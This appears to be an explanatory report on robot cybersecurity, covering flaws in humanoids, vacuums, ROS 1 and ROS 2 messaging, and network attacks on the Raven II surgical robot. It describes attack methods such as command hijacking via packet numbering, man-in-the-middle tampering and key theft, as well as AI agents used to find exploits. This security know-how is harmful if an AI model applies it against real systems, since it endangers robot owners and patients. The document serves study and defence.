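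The exoskeleton checked updates with a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of the file. Like the login on ABB's controller, this was a sensible protection against mistakes but did nothing to stop attackers. A checksum detects accidental damage during a download, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new checksum to match. The attacker could not produce a new signature without the manufacturer's key.

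The window cleaner accepted firmware data over Bluetooth from anyone. HOBOT also distributed updates over an unencrypted web connection, so a man-in-the-middle could replace them. The researchers sent the robot only harmless test data, showing that it would accept unsigned data. They did not get it to run altered firmware, so IOActive's statement that replacement is "trivially achievable" is slightly stronger than the test supports.

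### Memory errors and other unchecked input

A program usually reserves a fixed amount of memory for incoming data. If it does not check the length, a message that is too long will overwrite whatever is stored next to that memory. Often the program crashes. But if the overwritten memory determines which code runs next, a carefully constructed message can make the program run the attacker's commands.

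IOActive's 2017 list contains no memory errors, but Quarta and colleagues found some in ABB's factory controller the same year. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme described a more recent example in *UniBLEed*, a report on the Unitree G1 EDU humanoid published on 27 August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the robot's Bluetooth program reserved 500 bytes for certain data and did not properly check whether the data fitted. Laflamme used this flaw to run commands with root access. The robot loaded the program at a different memory address each time as a defence, but a separate flaw let him find the address.

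Command injection is a related but simpler flaw. A program takes text from outside, such as the name of a Wi-Fi network, and pastes it into an operating system command without checking whether the text itself contains commands. The 2025 attack on the G1 worked this way.

### Weak cloud permissions

A robot vacuum that its owner can control from anywhere typically connects to a server run by the manufacturer or a cloud company. The server has to authenticate the vacuum and check what it is authorised to do. If the server skips the authorisation check, one authenticated vacuum can send commands to all the others.

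Each Shark vacuum, made by the American company SharkNinja, stored a digital certificate that proved its identity to Amazon's cloud service. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 opened a vacuum he owned with a screwdriver and copied its certificate. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that the cloud then accepted his messages to any Shark vacuum in the same Amazon region, and that many models would run a command contained in such a message. He took control of a second vacuum, which he had bought for the test, and watched through its camera as it drove around.

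Tokay0 watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. He took the type of reply sent by 673,816 of these machines as evidence that they could run such commands. He did not attack these machines, and he has taken over only one vacuum.

The second vacuum had newer firmware and a certificate with correctly narrow permissions, so it could not have been used to attack others. But it was still vulnerable to attack with an older vacuum's certificate. Tokay0 thinks the company had corrected the permissions for newer machines without replacing the old certificates. Amazon offers customers an automatic check for such overly broad permissions, which it rates as critical. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State called the case "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

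DJI's Romo vacuums had a similar flaw. In February 2026 an engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his own Romo with a game controller. He discovered that the server accepted his vacuum's access token for roughly 7,000 others in more than 20 countries, according to IAPP's *Thought for the week*. He could see their floor plans and live video.

The 2017 survey contains no comparable case. It did find robots that failed to restrict what a user could do, but those flaws were in the robots themselves. The survey mainly examined apps and firmware, so it might have missed any flaw like Shark's.

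A flaw in a cloud service can expose far more robots than a missing password on a single machine, but it is easier to repair. SharkNinja fixed its flaw on 20 July 2026 by changing its cloud service, and owners did not have to install anything, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

### Leaks of private data

Robots collect a lot of information about the places where they work. Attackers can steal it through any of the flaws above, and some robots also send it out by design. Cerrudo and Apa found apps that sent the user's location and details of the phone and its network to remote servers without consent. Some robots also gave out private information without requiring authentication.

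The Hookii lawnmower stored more than 8.4 gigabytes of data, including camera images and a detailed three-dimensional map of the owner's property. It began sending data as soon as it was switched on, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found no way for the owner to refuse. Blocking it on the home Wi-Fi would not have been enough, because the mower also had its own mobile data connection. The researchers also noticed that an unidentified outside computer had been connected to the company's message server for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes. It could have belonged to an intruder, another researcher or somebody working for Hookii.

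The exoskeleton recorded its wearer's steps, changes in altitude and walking patterns. Anyone who knew a device's identification number could get its usage history and its owner's email address from the company's server without logging in, and the numbers were easy to work out. The company had also left the password for a support mailbox in its software. The researchers retrieved 20 emails and estimated from the mailbox's data that it held about 3,300, some of which contained account recovery codes.

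According to the study, the lawnmower's data collection violates 21 articles of the EU's data protection law. That list comes from a report produced during the AI-assisted assessment, and no regulator or court has ruled on it. The lawnmower also lacks any consent mechanism, a simpler finding that does not depend on the legal analysis.

### How the flaws combine

Several of these flaws may be harmless alone but together give an attacker complete control. Laflamme's main attack on the G1 EDU needed a security failure at nearly every stage.

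Laflamme started with a Bluetooth connection, which the robot accepted without pairing. Any device connected this way could request the robot's secret key and receive it in encrypted form. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could pass the robot's authentication and make it join a Wi-Fi network that he controlled. The memory error then gave him root access to the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers.

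Unitree's design was better than the one Makris and Finisterre had attacked a year earlier, in which one key worked on every robot, because an attacker now needed the individual robot's key. But the cloud service gave that key to strangers, which undid much of the improvement.

Laflamme showed that a hacked G1 could attack another one nearby, but he tested this with only two robots in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). It is unknown whether an infection would spread through a warehouse. Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. On 1 September it released new firmware that blocks the rest of the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., but Laflamme has not tested it.

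### How common are these flaws?

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. The security company VicOne, which sells products for protecting robots, helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, based on data up to 16 November.

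The database had 255 records about robots. In 167 of them (65.5%), an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without logging in and without any action by the user. Only 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. In the group's own judgment, 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but this is not a count of attacks.

The database records only flaws that somebody looked for, found and made public. It leaves out robots that passed every test and robots that nobody has examined. The figures therefore don't show that two thirds of robots can be taken over by strangers, or that two thirds of all robot flaws are of this type. Estimating how common a flaw is would require testing a representative sample of robots, including those that turn out to be secure, and nobody has done this.

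Researchers choose robots they can get hold of. Laflamme's earlier work is typical. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how he and a colleague, Ruikai Peng, pooled their money to buy a Unitree Go2 robot dog, then spent seven days in Peng's home finding ways to take it over. Unitree's robots are popular and cheaper than many competitors, so their flaws may be well represented for reasons unrelated to how carefully Unitree writes its software. Researchers may also prefer remote attacks, which are more dangerous and attract more attention. That preference would raise the 65.5% figure even if most robot flaws required physical access.

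The records also vary widely in how much they cover. One record covers the 2025 command injection flaw in four Unitree models, while the HOBOT window cleaner alone has 17 flaws in the March 2026 study. One flaw in Shark's cloud permissions may have exposed hundreds of thousands of vacuums. The type recorded for a flaw can also depend on who files it. The security company VulnCheck classifies Laflamme's Bluetooth attack as both a memory error and missing authentication in *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists only missing authentication.

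Many flaws never get an identifier in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the main public catalogue. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request identifiers for their 38 flaws because they think the system does little to get products repaired, so a database that relied on CVE would miss all of them. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes an earlier list, started by Alias Robotics, that depended on voluntary contributions. Such a list grows when contributors are active, whether or not robots are becoming less secure.

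The figure for fixes needs similar care, because a company may repair a flaw without confirming it publicly. Still, robots did much worse than AI software in the same database, which is a bad sign. Better record-keeping in software projects could explain part of the gap, but the gap also fits what Quarta and colleagues found about the difficulty of updating robots.

The cases show that elementary flaws still occur in new products from several manufacturers. IOActive calls the types of flaw in 2017 and 2026 "identical". That is largely true of missing logins, readable traffic and unsigned updates, but the Shark and DJI cases suggest that the growth of cloud services has added an important type that the 2017 survey did not find.

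### Has AI removed the need for specialist skill?

IOActive also claims that robots used to be partly protected by the specialised knowledge needed to attack them, and that this barrier "no longer exists". The claim rests mainly on the March 2026 study. The researchers gave CAI only the name of each product. The agent then looked for ways to connect, tested for weaknesses and wrote programs to exploit them. The researchers report that it worked for about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts.

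This is impressive, but it does not test whether a beginner could do the same. Human operators guided the agent throughout, and the eight authors include Laflamme, Peng and Apa, all of whom had hacked robots before. The researchers did not control the time measurements. They scored the severity of the flaws themselves, and did not confirm two of the exoskeleton's 12 flaws with a working attack. According to the abstract, finding the flaws would previously have taken months, but 33 hours is less than one person's working week. An independent human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours.

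IOActive's summary also overstates the results. It says that 177 Bluetooth commands on the exoskeleton could be executed without authentication from up to 70 metres away. The study took the 177 commands from an analysis of the app's code, and the 70-metre range from a data sheet for the radio module in the window cleaner.

This kind of flaw was also easy to exploit before AI agents came along. Using a service that has no password takes little expertise, and Zhu and colleagues had already observed in 2021 that unskilled attackers could succeed against robots. Harder attacks still took time. Paganini reports that Laflamme spent about three months on the G1.

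Azdoufal's discovery is better evidence for IOActive's claim, because he was not trying to test anyone's security. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* describes him as an independent engineer who used AI to build his remote control app. He had technical skill, though, and DJI's server was not well protected.

AI has also become much better at finding subtle flaws. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published results in which its Claude models, given only the code, found 11 of 21 known errors of a type that older automatic tools often miss. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the models also found new errors, including more than a hundred in one part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many robots run on. An attacker who knows little about robots can now probably find flaws that would have required an expert in 2017, although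 no published experiment has compared novices with and without AI on a real robot.

An attacker may still need a robot to practise on. A G1 costs about $20,000, which will deter some people, but one vacuum and a screwdriver were enough for the Shark flaw.

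## How do a robot's programs decide which messages to trust?

Many research robots used software designed without authentication. Willow Garage, a Californian robotics company, introduced ROS in 2007. ROS divides a robot's software into separate programs, often spread over several computers. One program may read the camera, another plan a route and another drive the wheels. They work together by exchanging messages, so anyone who can insert a message can change what the robot does. The original version, now called ROS 1, relied on the network to block outsiders.

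### How ROS 1 connects two programs

Suppose a wheeled robot has a planner, which sets the speed, and a wheel driver, which turns speed commands into motor movements. They find each other through a directory program called the master. The planner registers with the master to publish speed commands on a topic, which is a named channel for messages. The wheel driver registers to subscribe to the same topic. The master gives the driver the planner's network address, and the driver connects to the planner. From then on, the commands go from the planner to the driver without passing through the master.

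When the driver connects, it must send its name, the topic, the type of message it expects, the full definition of that type and a short code called an MD5 sum. *TCPROS*, the technical description of the usual connection method, lists these fields and requires the planner, as publisher, to send back only the type and the MD5 sum. Neither side sends a password, key or certificate. The driver can give any name, and the planner doesn't have to give one.

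ROS calculates the MD5 sum, a short fingerprint of a text, from the definition of the message type. This definition specifies, for example, that a speed command contains three numbers for movement in a straight line and three for rotation. If two programs had different versions of the definition, the receiver would misread the numbers, so ROS refuses the connection. Morante and colleagues describe this as a check, made once at the start, that both parties agree on the layout. It does not cover the numbers themselves or identify the sender, although it can look like a security check because MD5 is a well-known cryptographic function.

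The check can still hinder an outsider by accident. The Brown University researchers who took control of the robot Herb2 could not move its neck at first, because the laboratory had never published the definition of that command. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* reports that they succeeded once the laboratory sent them the file. But the definitions of standard messages, such as speed commands, are public and come with ROS.

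Suppose an unknown program on another computer registers with the master as another publisher of speed commands. The master accepts it because a topic may have several publishers. It then notifies the wheel driver, which connects to the unknown program as it did to the planner. The planner sends a command to move forward at 0.2 metres per second, and the unknown program sends one for 1 metre per second. Both are in the correct format, and neither contains proof of who sent it. The driver has no basis for preferring the planner, so it carries out each command as it arrives. If the unknown program sends commands ten times as often, the robot will mostly follow those.

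An attacker can also shut down the planner by starting a second program with the same name, because ROS 1 allows only one program per name (Amini, Sulaiman and Kurais, 2018, *CryptoROS*). More subtly, the attacker can send the wheel driver a fake notice from the master that names his own program as the publisher. He can then receive the planner's commands, alter them and pass them on (a man-in-the-middle attack). ROS 1 sends everything unencrypted and cannot detect the change.

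YARP, the alternative to ROS, also let anyone who could reach a program's network port connect to it, unless the user had set up the optional authentication.

### Why the design suited a laboratory

ROS 1 made experiments easy. A student could start a program that displayed a laser scanner's readings without changing the scanner's software, then stop it and try another. An access check would have required someone to issue a key and update the permissions for each new program. In *SROS*, White, Christensen and Quigley (2016) say that researchers' preference for flexibility and rapid prototyping shaped the original software. This is partly an insider's account, because Quigley was the lead author of the 2009 paper that introduced ROS.

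According to *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, the designers deliberately left security out because they had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. However, every PR2, Willow Garage's own research robot, shipped with a virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved outside computers join a private network through an encrypted connection. This was reasonable as long as everyone on the laboratory's network was trustworthy and nobody else could reach the master.

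In 2012, McClean and colleagues tested what would happen without that protection by taking a small car-like robot to the hacker conference DEF CON 20. It had two cameras, a compass and a single-board computer running ROS. Visitors could drive it through a web page and were invited to attack it. Amini and colleagues report that one visitor who knew ROS bypassed the web page and drove the robot by publishing messages directly. In their 2013 paper, McClean and colleagues also listed unprotected network ports and unencrypted stored data as weaknesses. The trial shows that the attack was practical for somebody with ordinary knowledge of ROS, but it did not measure how often people would attack a robot without being invited to.

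### How many robots were exposed?

In *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, DeMarinis and four colleagues at Brown measured how often people left a ROS master open to the internet. They scanned about 3.7 billion public internet addresses three times between December 2017 and January 2018. Each scan took a week. They first looked for computers that accepted connections on port 11311, which a ROS master normally uses, and excluded machines that answered on every port. They then sent a web request that causes a master to return a characteristic error, and finally asked each master for the names of its topics and settings. They read no sensor data and sent no commands without the owner's permission.

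The three scans found 144, 122 and 102 systems, in 28 countries. More than 70% were on the networks of universities or research institutions. Many were simulations, or masters with nothing else running, rather than robots. Only 19, 13 and 12 systems had topic names that suggested both sensors and motors and showed no sign of a simulator.

Two of the exposed robots belonged to the researchers. They had opened a port on their router to work remotely with a Baxter, a two-armed robot, and had forgotten to close it. The router still blocked incoming connections to the robot's other programs, so an outsider could not see through its cameras. But in ROS 1 the subscriber opens the connection to the publisher. When the researchers published commands from outside, the robot connected to their computer, which the router allowed, and they could send it new positions for its arms.

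Chen, Der and colleagues, in *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, repeated the scans in late 2023 with nearly the same method.

| | December 2017 – January 2018 | September – November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ROS 1 systems found in each scan | 144, 122, 102 | 202, 196, 185 |
| Average | 123 | 194 |
| Share on research networks | about 70% | about 35% |
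| Cleaning robots in each scan | none identified | 56, 65, 50 |

Without the cleaning robots, the 2023 average would have been about 137, only slightly above the average six years earlier. So most of the increase came from manufacturers putting ROS, which was designed for laboratories, into products for homes and businesses. The owners probably did not know their products were running it.

Chen and colleagues also looked for attackers by setting up 38 decoy ROS systems on cloud servers around the world and recording the traffic for about two months. More than 220 addresses sent the decoys over 4,000 packets. Some senders seemed to be looking for weaknesses in other software, but none appeared to be searching for ROS with malicious intent. This only partly supports the view that criminals had little interest in robots, because the decoys ran a beginner's exercise in which one program sends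 a line of text to another. An attacker who wanted a robot would have had no reason to stay.

### Attempts to repair ROS 1

Around 2016 several groups tried to add the missing checks. White and colleagues proposed SROS, which encrypted all connections with TLS and gave every program a certificate, a digital ID signed by an authority that the other programs trust. The certificate also listed what the program was allowed to do. For example, a camera program might be allowed to publish images but not speed commands. SROS could draft these rules by monitoring a robot in normal use, so developers didn't have to write them by hand.

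SROS had practical drawbacks. Amini and colleagues note that in 2018 it still worked only with Python programs, although many ROS programs are written in C++. Changing a program's permissions meant cancelling its certificate and issuing a new one. Another project, Secure ROS, modified ROS 1 to use IPsec, a standard for protecting traffic between computers.

Other groups tried to secure ROS without changing it. In one scheme, a separate program encrypted sensor messages and published them to a second topic, but the unencrypted originals remained available on the first. CryptoROS, which Amini and colleagues proposed, placed an encrypting go-between next to each program but left the master unprotected. By 2022, developers had turned to ROS 2, and according to *SROS2*, nobody was actively maintaining the early efforts to secure ROS 1.

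### What ROS 2 changed

ROS 2 has no master. Its programs find each other and exchange messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), an existing industrial standard with several implementations. Its security extension, DDS Security, provides the checks that ROS 1 lacked. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes the extension's main functions as authentication, access control and encryption.

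With these switched on, the wheel driver would ignore the unknown program in the earlier example because it has no certificate signed by the robot's certificate authority. Before exchanging any commands, the driver and the planner each present such a certificate and answer a challenge that requires the matching secret key. They then agree on a shared key, which they use to encrypt their messages and detect any changes. An attacker who took over the camera program would have a valid certificate, but the signed permissions file would not allow that program to publish speed commands.

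Setting this up by hand is laborious, so Mayoral-Vilches, White and two colleagues built the tools described in *SROS2*. One command created the certificate authorities, another inspected the running robot and drafted the permissions, and a third generated the keys and signed files. They tried the tools on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, with widely used navigation software. The inspection recorded only a single moment, so it could miss brief requests between programs. Developers then had to run the robot with the rules enforced, see what failed, add the missing permissions, and repeat until everything worked. The tools also offered no special help with copying the keys safely onto the robots.

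### Is the protection on by default?

ROS 2 Design's *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* states that ROS 2 enables none of the DDS security features by default. The current manual, ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 Security*, describes a master switch that is off unless the user turns it on. ROS 2 documentation's *Setting up security* shows the settings a user must enter, including the location of the keys and an instruction to enforce the rules. Without that instruction, a program that cannot find its security files starts unprotected.

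A newly installed ROS 2 robot will therefore accept the unknown program's speed commands much as a ROS 1 robot would, but the ROS 2 robot's owner can prevent this with supported tools. Sabouri points out that the open network sockets on the Vision 60 robot dog were more dangerous because ROS 2 installations often run without authentication, so a device plugged into one of the sockets might gain immediate access to the robot's controls.

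There is a reasonable case for leaving security off at first, because a beginner who has to create certificates before two programs can exchange a line of text may give up. The people who learn ROS with security off are also the ones who later build products with it. But leaving it off is how ROS 1 ended up in household cleaning robots without any protection. A safer compromise would be for manufacturers to ship robots only with security switched on.

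### How much delay does it add?

The delay that security adds to a robot's messages depends on the processor, the network and the size of the messages. Sandoval, in *Cyber Security Testing of the Robot Operating System in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, found that ROS 2's security stopped the attacks he tried on simulated drones but caused a measurable delay. *Distributed Robotic Systems in the Edge-Cloud Continuum with ROS 2* (2022) cites experiments on wired, wireless and VPN connections. Developers could use these experiments to choose settings that meet their timing needs.

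The delay a robot can tolerate depends on the link. A four-legged robot may update its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, which leaves 1 to 10 milliseconds for each update, including any encryption. A planner that sends a new speed ten times a second has 100 milliseconds. So timing may justify leaving a few fast internal links unprotected, but not the whole robot. Speed commands are rarely secret, so they mainly need authentication, but *SROS2* acknowledges that its tools made it difficult to configure authentication and encryption separately.

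### What flaws did researchers find in it?

Most published attacks on ROS 2's security target the keys, the permissions or the underlying computer rather than the encryption itself. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, observed that DDS Security assumes a secure operating system. They exploited this by spying on the encryption software from another process on the same computer, and by altering the file that tells DDS where to find its sensitive data. An attacker needs some access to the robot for either method, but there were many ways to get it on the robots described so far.

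Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a formal model of how ROS 2 programs communicate and used software to search it for violations of security rules. They found four vulnerabilities. Sabouri describes one that let a program keep its access after the administrator had withdrawn it. The project's page, *secure sros2*, reports that in July 2022 ROS 2's developers added a way to revoke certificates.

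Later work looked at shared systems and at how people install the software. In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi (2025) studied ROS 2 systems shared by several parties and devised ways for an attacker to gain extra privileges or make the system leak information. In a 2025 experiment that Sabouri describes, researchers planted malicious code in a copy of the SROS2 tools. The code stole the keys as the user created them and sent them out disguised as routine internet address lookups. An attacker with those keys would have passed every later check, even though the checks worked correctly.

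The DDS products themselves also have serious flaws, according to *Cybersecurity in the ROS 2 communication middleware*, which examined six of them. The paper also showed that a specially made packet could reveal ROS 2 programs on a network. By late 2023 the public search engine Shodan was sending the same packet across the internet, as Chen and colleagues discovered when it reached their decoys. Sabouri cites a count of 643 DDS services visible from the internet in 34 countries. Other industries also use DDS, so this is not a count of robots.

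DDS Security is still worth using despite these findings, because it stops the easiest attack, which uses an unknown program with no certificate.

### How widely is it used in 2026?

Nobody has counted how many ROS 2 robots have security switched on. Sabouri concludes from earlier studies that teams often skip security because of the work of configuring certificates, and that others set it up only partly but believe they are protected. Teaching material seems to neglect security too. The *Cybersecurity* chapter of one online course, ROS2 Tutorial, is still marked as under construction.

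The figures for ROS 1 are better. Official support for its last release, Noetic, ended on 31 May 2025. The announcement, *ROS Noetic End-of-Life*, said that 80% of the community had already moved to ROS 2. Yet the *2025 ROS Metrics Report* counted 11.6 million downloads of ROS 1 packages in October 2025, only 5% fewer than a year earlier. Downloads are a poor measure of how many robots run ROS 1, because automated systems may download the same package many times and a finished robot may never download anything. But they show that many people were still building or maintaining ROS 1 software five months after support ended.

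Some manufacturers took longer to move. The Spanish company PAL Robotics supported ROS 1 on its robots until April 2026, according to its *Moving forward together*. Owners who cannot switch can get further security updates from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, which advertises the service in *ROS Noetic is EOL*. These updates can fix programming errors, but they do not enable the master to distinguish the planner from an unknown program, so owners of ROS 1 robots still depend on a firewall or a VPN, as the Brown researchers recommended in 2018.

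## Can a surgical robot be taken over through its network link?

The Raven II surgical robot, developed at the University of Washington, ran on ROS but received the surgeon's commands through a separate protocol. Like ROS 1, the robot did not check who had sent them. In 2015 Bonaci and colleagues at the same university used this weakness to disrupt a simple task, take control away from the operator and keep the robot from working at all.

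### What the surgeon's console sends

The Interoperable Telesurgery Protocol (ITP) lets consoles and robots of different designs work together. According to *Experimental Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks on Teleoperated Robotic Systems* (Bonaci, Yan and colleagues, 2015), each message contains a small change in the position and angle of the robot's tools, the state of the graspers, a setting that coordinates console and robot, a sequence number and a checksum. The console sends about 1,000 messages a second.

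ITP uses UDP (User Datagram Protocol), which sends each packet once and does not check whether it arrived. That suits live control, because a command that arrives half a second late is useless. Surgical tools also move continuously, so losing a few small steps out of a thousand hardly matters. This reasoning holds for accidental losses, but an attacker can choose which packets to drop.

Bonaci and colleagues expected an attacker to target the final network link to the robot. On a battlefield or in a disaster area, that link would probably be wireless. In the laboratory, they connected the console, the robot and an attacking computer through a network hub. Twenty engineering and computer science students, aged 19 to 28, took part, although each test used only some of them. The students did a simplified version of a standard exercise in which surgeons move six rubber blocks across a pegboard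 and back, passing each block between hands in midair. The students moved only three blocks, in one direction, and could use either hand. They knew that attacks might happen, but not when or what kind.

The researchers distinguished three classes of attack. In intention modification, the attacker changes the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot. In intention manipulation, the attacker changes the video or touch feedback to mislead the surgeon. In hijacking, the robot ignores the surgeon and follows the attacker. False feedback is harder to produce, because video involves so much data, but the surgeon is less likely to notice it. The researchers tested intention manipulation only by delaying the feedback, so their evidence is about the other two classes.

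### Interfering with the surgeon's commands

The researchers interfered with commands by placing the attacking computer between the console and the robot as a man-in-the-middle. The crudest attacks required no knowledge of the protocol. When the computer forwarded packets in random order, the robot skipped the ones that arrived late and its arms jerked. When the computer dropped 55% of the packets at random, students could still operate the robot but had trouble grasping the blocks. At 90%, the robot was almost unusable, especially for small, precise movements. Dropping packets in groups of 100, about a tenth of a second's worth, made the arms jerky even when the total loss was 20% or less.

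Bonaci and colleagues also delayed every command and feedback message, and report that this made the task take about five times as long on average. They published times for only three students, who averaged 46 seconds without a delay. Delays of around 100 milliseconds raised this to 112 seconds, and delays that varied between 300 and 700 milliseconds raised it to 535 seconds. Across all six kinds of delay in the published table, the average is closer to seven times the normal time than to five.

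Delays clearly made the work slower, but "fivefold" is a rough estimate. With delays of 100 to 250 milliseconds, one student finished in 87 seconds and another took 555. Ten students rated how hard the task felt, and their ratings did not differ reliably between kinds of delay. Random delays may also have put packets out of order. The robot would then have skipped many of them, and the delay alone would not explain the slowdown.

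Students coped better with altered commands. The researchers changed the size and direction of movements, reversed the graspers' open and closed states, and inverted the two arms. Changing the grasper state in a single packet was enough to disrupt the task. Small false changes in position were the hardest to notice, while large ones triggered the robot's safety limits, which cut the motor current and visibly slowed the arms. All five students who rated these attacks finished the task and adapted within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even to inverted arms. One of them apparently noticed nothing. Random combinations of these attacks did cause errors, such as dropped blocks and emergency stops.

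A second of confusion does little harm in a pegboard task, but it could do a lot when a blade is next to an artery. Bonaci and colleagues do not report how far the arms strayed before the students adapted.

### How one packet displaced the surgeon

Hijacking took less effort, because the attacker only had to read one message and send another.

The attack exploited the robot's rules for packet numbers. UDP packets can arrive out of order, so the robot acted only on packets with a higher number than the last one it had accepted. Because networks lose some packets, it also tolerated gaps of up to about a second's worth. These rules make sense on an unreliable network without attackers, but they let an attacker take control by sending a false packet numbered somewhat ahead of the surgeon's. The robot accepted that packet as the newest, discarded the surgeon's real packets as out of date, and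 followed the attacker for as long as the attacker's numbers stayed ahead.

An attacker could use the same method to disable the robot through its own safety system. If a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area, the software halts the whole robot. The researchers sent a false packet containing such a command, and the robot stopped. By sending it repeatedly, they prevented anyone from restarting the robot properly, which would have made surgery impossible. The safety check was still necessary, because without it a hijacker could make the dangerous movements. The robot needed to reject commands from unauthorized senders before checking whether the commands were safe.

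Authentication would have blocked these false packets, but not a flood of traffic. In their companion study, Bonaci and colleagues had six students move blocks while another computer bombarded the console and the robot with fake packets. They report that a standard measure of performance fell by more than a factor of ten under the heavier flood. They calculated this measure from the slope of a line fitted through four levels of difficulty, after removing outliers, and it makes the effect look larger than the movement times do. An average movement took 4.8 seconds without an attack and 7.0 seconds under the heavier flood, about 46% longer. But the researchers deliberately kept the flood just weak enough for the robot to remain usable, so a real attacker could do worse.

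### What would protection cost?

Bonaci and colleagues recommended that any remotely operated robot on a public network should at least authenticate every packet. This requires a shared secret, which staff at both ends can agree on by phone. The researchers also proposed limiting how fast the robot carries out a burst of commands and raising an alarm when two streams of commands arrive at once.

Their suggestion to check the checksum in each message was weaker. They thought it would have prevented the altered commands, but an attacker who knows the format can calculate a new checksum, as with the exoskeleton's unsigned updates.

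To measure the overhead of encryption, the researchers passed the robot's traffic through a separate computer with a 2.5 GHz processor and encrypted it with AES (Advanced Encryption Standard), a widely used method. Processor load did not rise noticeably. Memory use rose by about 3 MB, a trivial amount even in 2015, and longer keys made no significant difference. However, the test did not run on the robot's own control computer, and the researchers published no figures for the added delay, although they concluded that the system stayed responsive.

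They doubted that the same approach would work for video, because encrypting and authenticating it would probably reduce the flow of packets too much, but they gave no measurements. A Japanese experiment ten years later suggests that this is not a problem with modern equipment. Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of data compression and security devices on telesurgery systems*, connected a surgical robot called hinotori to a console about 30 km away. Encrypting the link with IPsec used about 5 megabits per second of capacity and added no delay. Compressing the video from 120 to 20 megabits per second saved far more capacity than the encryption used, and the surgeons operating on artificial organs found the robot just as easy to control.

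### An attacker inside the control software

Encrypting the link protects a command only until it reaches the robot. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked the Raven II from inside its control computer. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the hospital's network and installed a program on that computer. This skips a difficult step, but they cite real cases of intruders entering hospital networks through medical devices, including a blood gas analyser and an X-ray machine.

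The Raven's software compared each motor command with fixed limits and then passed it to a circuit board that controlled the motors. The malicious program altered commands after this check, and the board did not check them again. The program also monitored the messages for a sign that the surgeon's foot was on the pedal, because brakes hold the arms still when it is not. The attack added about 2.3 microseconds to a 1,000-microsecond control cycle, too little for anyone to notice.

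The arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and the robot then went into emergency stop. In some cases the jump broke the cables that move the arms. The students in the earlier experiment needed at least a second to adapt, so a surgeon could not correct such a jump in time. The hospital might also mistake it for a mechanical fault. The robot's closed-loop control corrected very small changes unless they lasted more than 64 milliseconds.

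To detect these attacks, Alemzadeh and colleagues built a mathematical model of the motors and of the three joints that mostly determine the tool's position. The model takes about 0.011 milliseconds to predict what a command would do, before the command reaches the motors. The system can then block any command that would make the tool jump by more than a millimetre within 1 to 2 milliseconds, a limit based on advice from surgeons. The researchers compared the model with the robot's own safety checks in 3,286 simulated runs.

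| Attack | Detector | Dangerous runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False surgeon inputs | Model | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| False surgeon inputs | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| False motor commands | Model | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
| False motor commands | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

The model's average accuracy was 90%, only slightly better than that of the robot's own checks. Its main advantage was that it missed far fewer dangerous movements, but it also wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless runs. Surgeons could hardly work with the robot if every alarm stopped it.

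### Can a monitor catch small changes?

False alarms are still the main obstacle. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, tried to find the smallest false movement that a monitor can detect. They altered recordings from a real Raven II and trained a machine-learning model to recognise the changes. The model could detect a sudden false change in the robot's reported position equivalent to 0.14 mm at the tool tip, well below the 1 mm they took as the clinical limit. A change that built up over about a quarter of a second had to reach 1.3 mm before the model could detect it.

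Given one altered stretch of data and one normal one, the model rated the altered one as more suspicious nine times out of ten. But during an operation, a monitor has to judge each stretch on its own, about 15,850 times an hour. If it were wrong about 1% of the normal ones, it would raise more than 150 false alarms an hour. When Zhang and colleagues limited the false alarms, the model could not reliably detect any of the three patterns of change they tried, whatever the size of the change.

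False position readings are less dangerous while a surgeon can see the arm. A robot operating on its own might try to correct an error that did not exist and move the arm to the wrong place.

General-purpose commercial security devices cannot interpret surgical robots' protocols, because robot makers keep those protocols secret. Morohashi and colleagues tested one such device during their remote operations. It added at most 2 milliseconds of delay and detected a simulated port scan, in which an intruder looks for ways into a computer, but it failed to recognise some of the robot's own packets. The test did not include a false surgical command, which a device that cannot read the robot's commands would probably miss.

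### Would the attacks work in a hospital?

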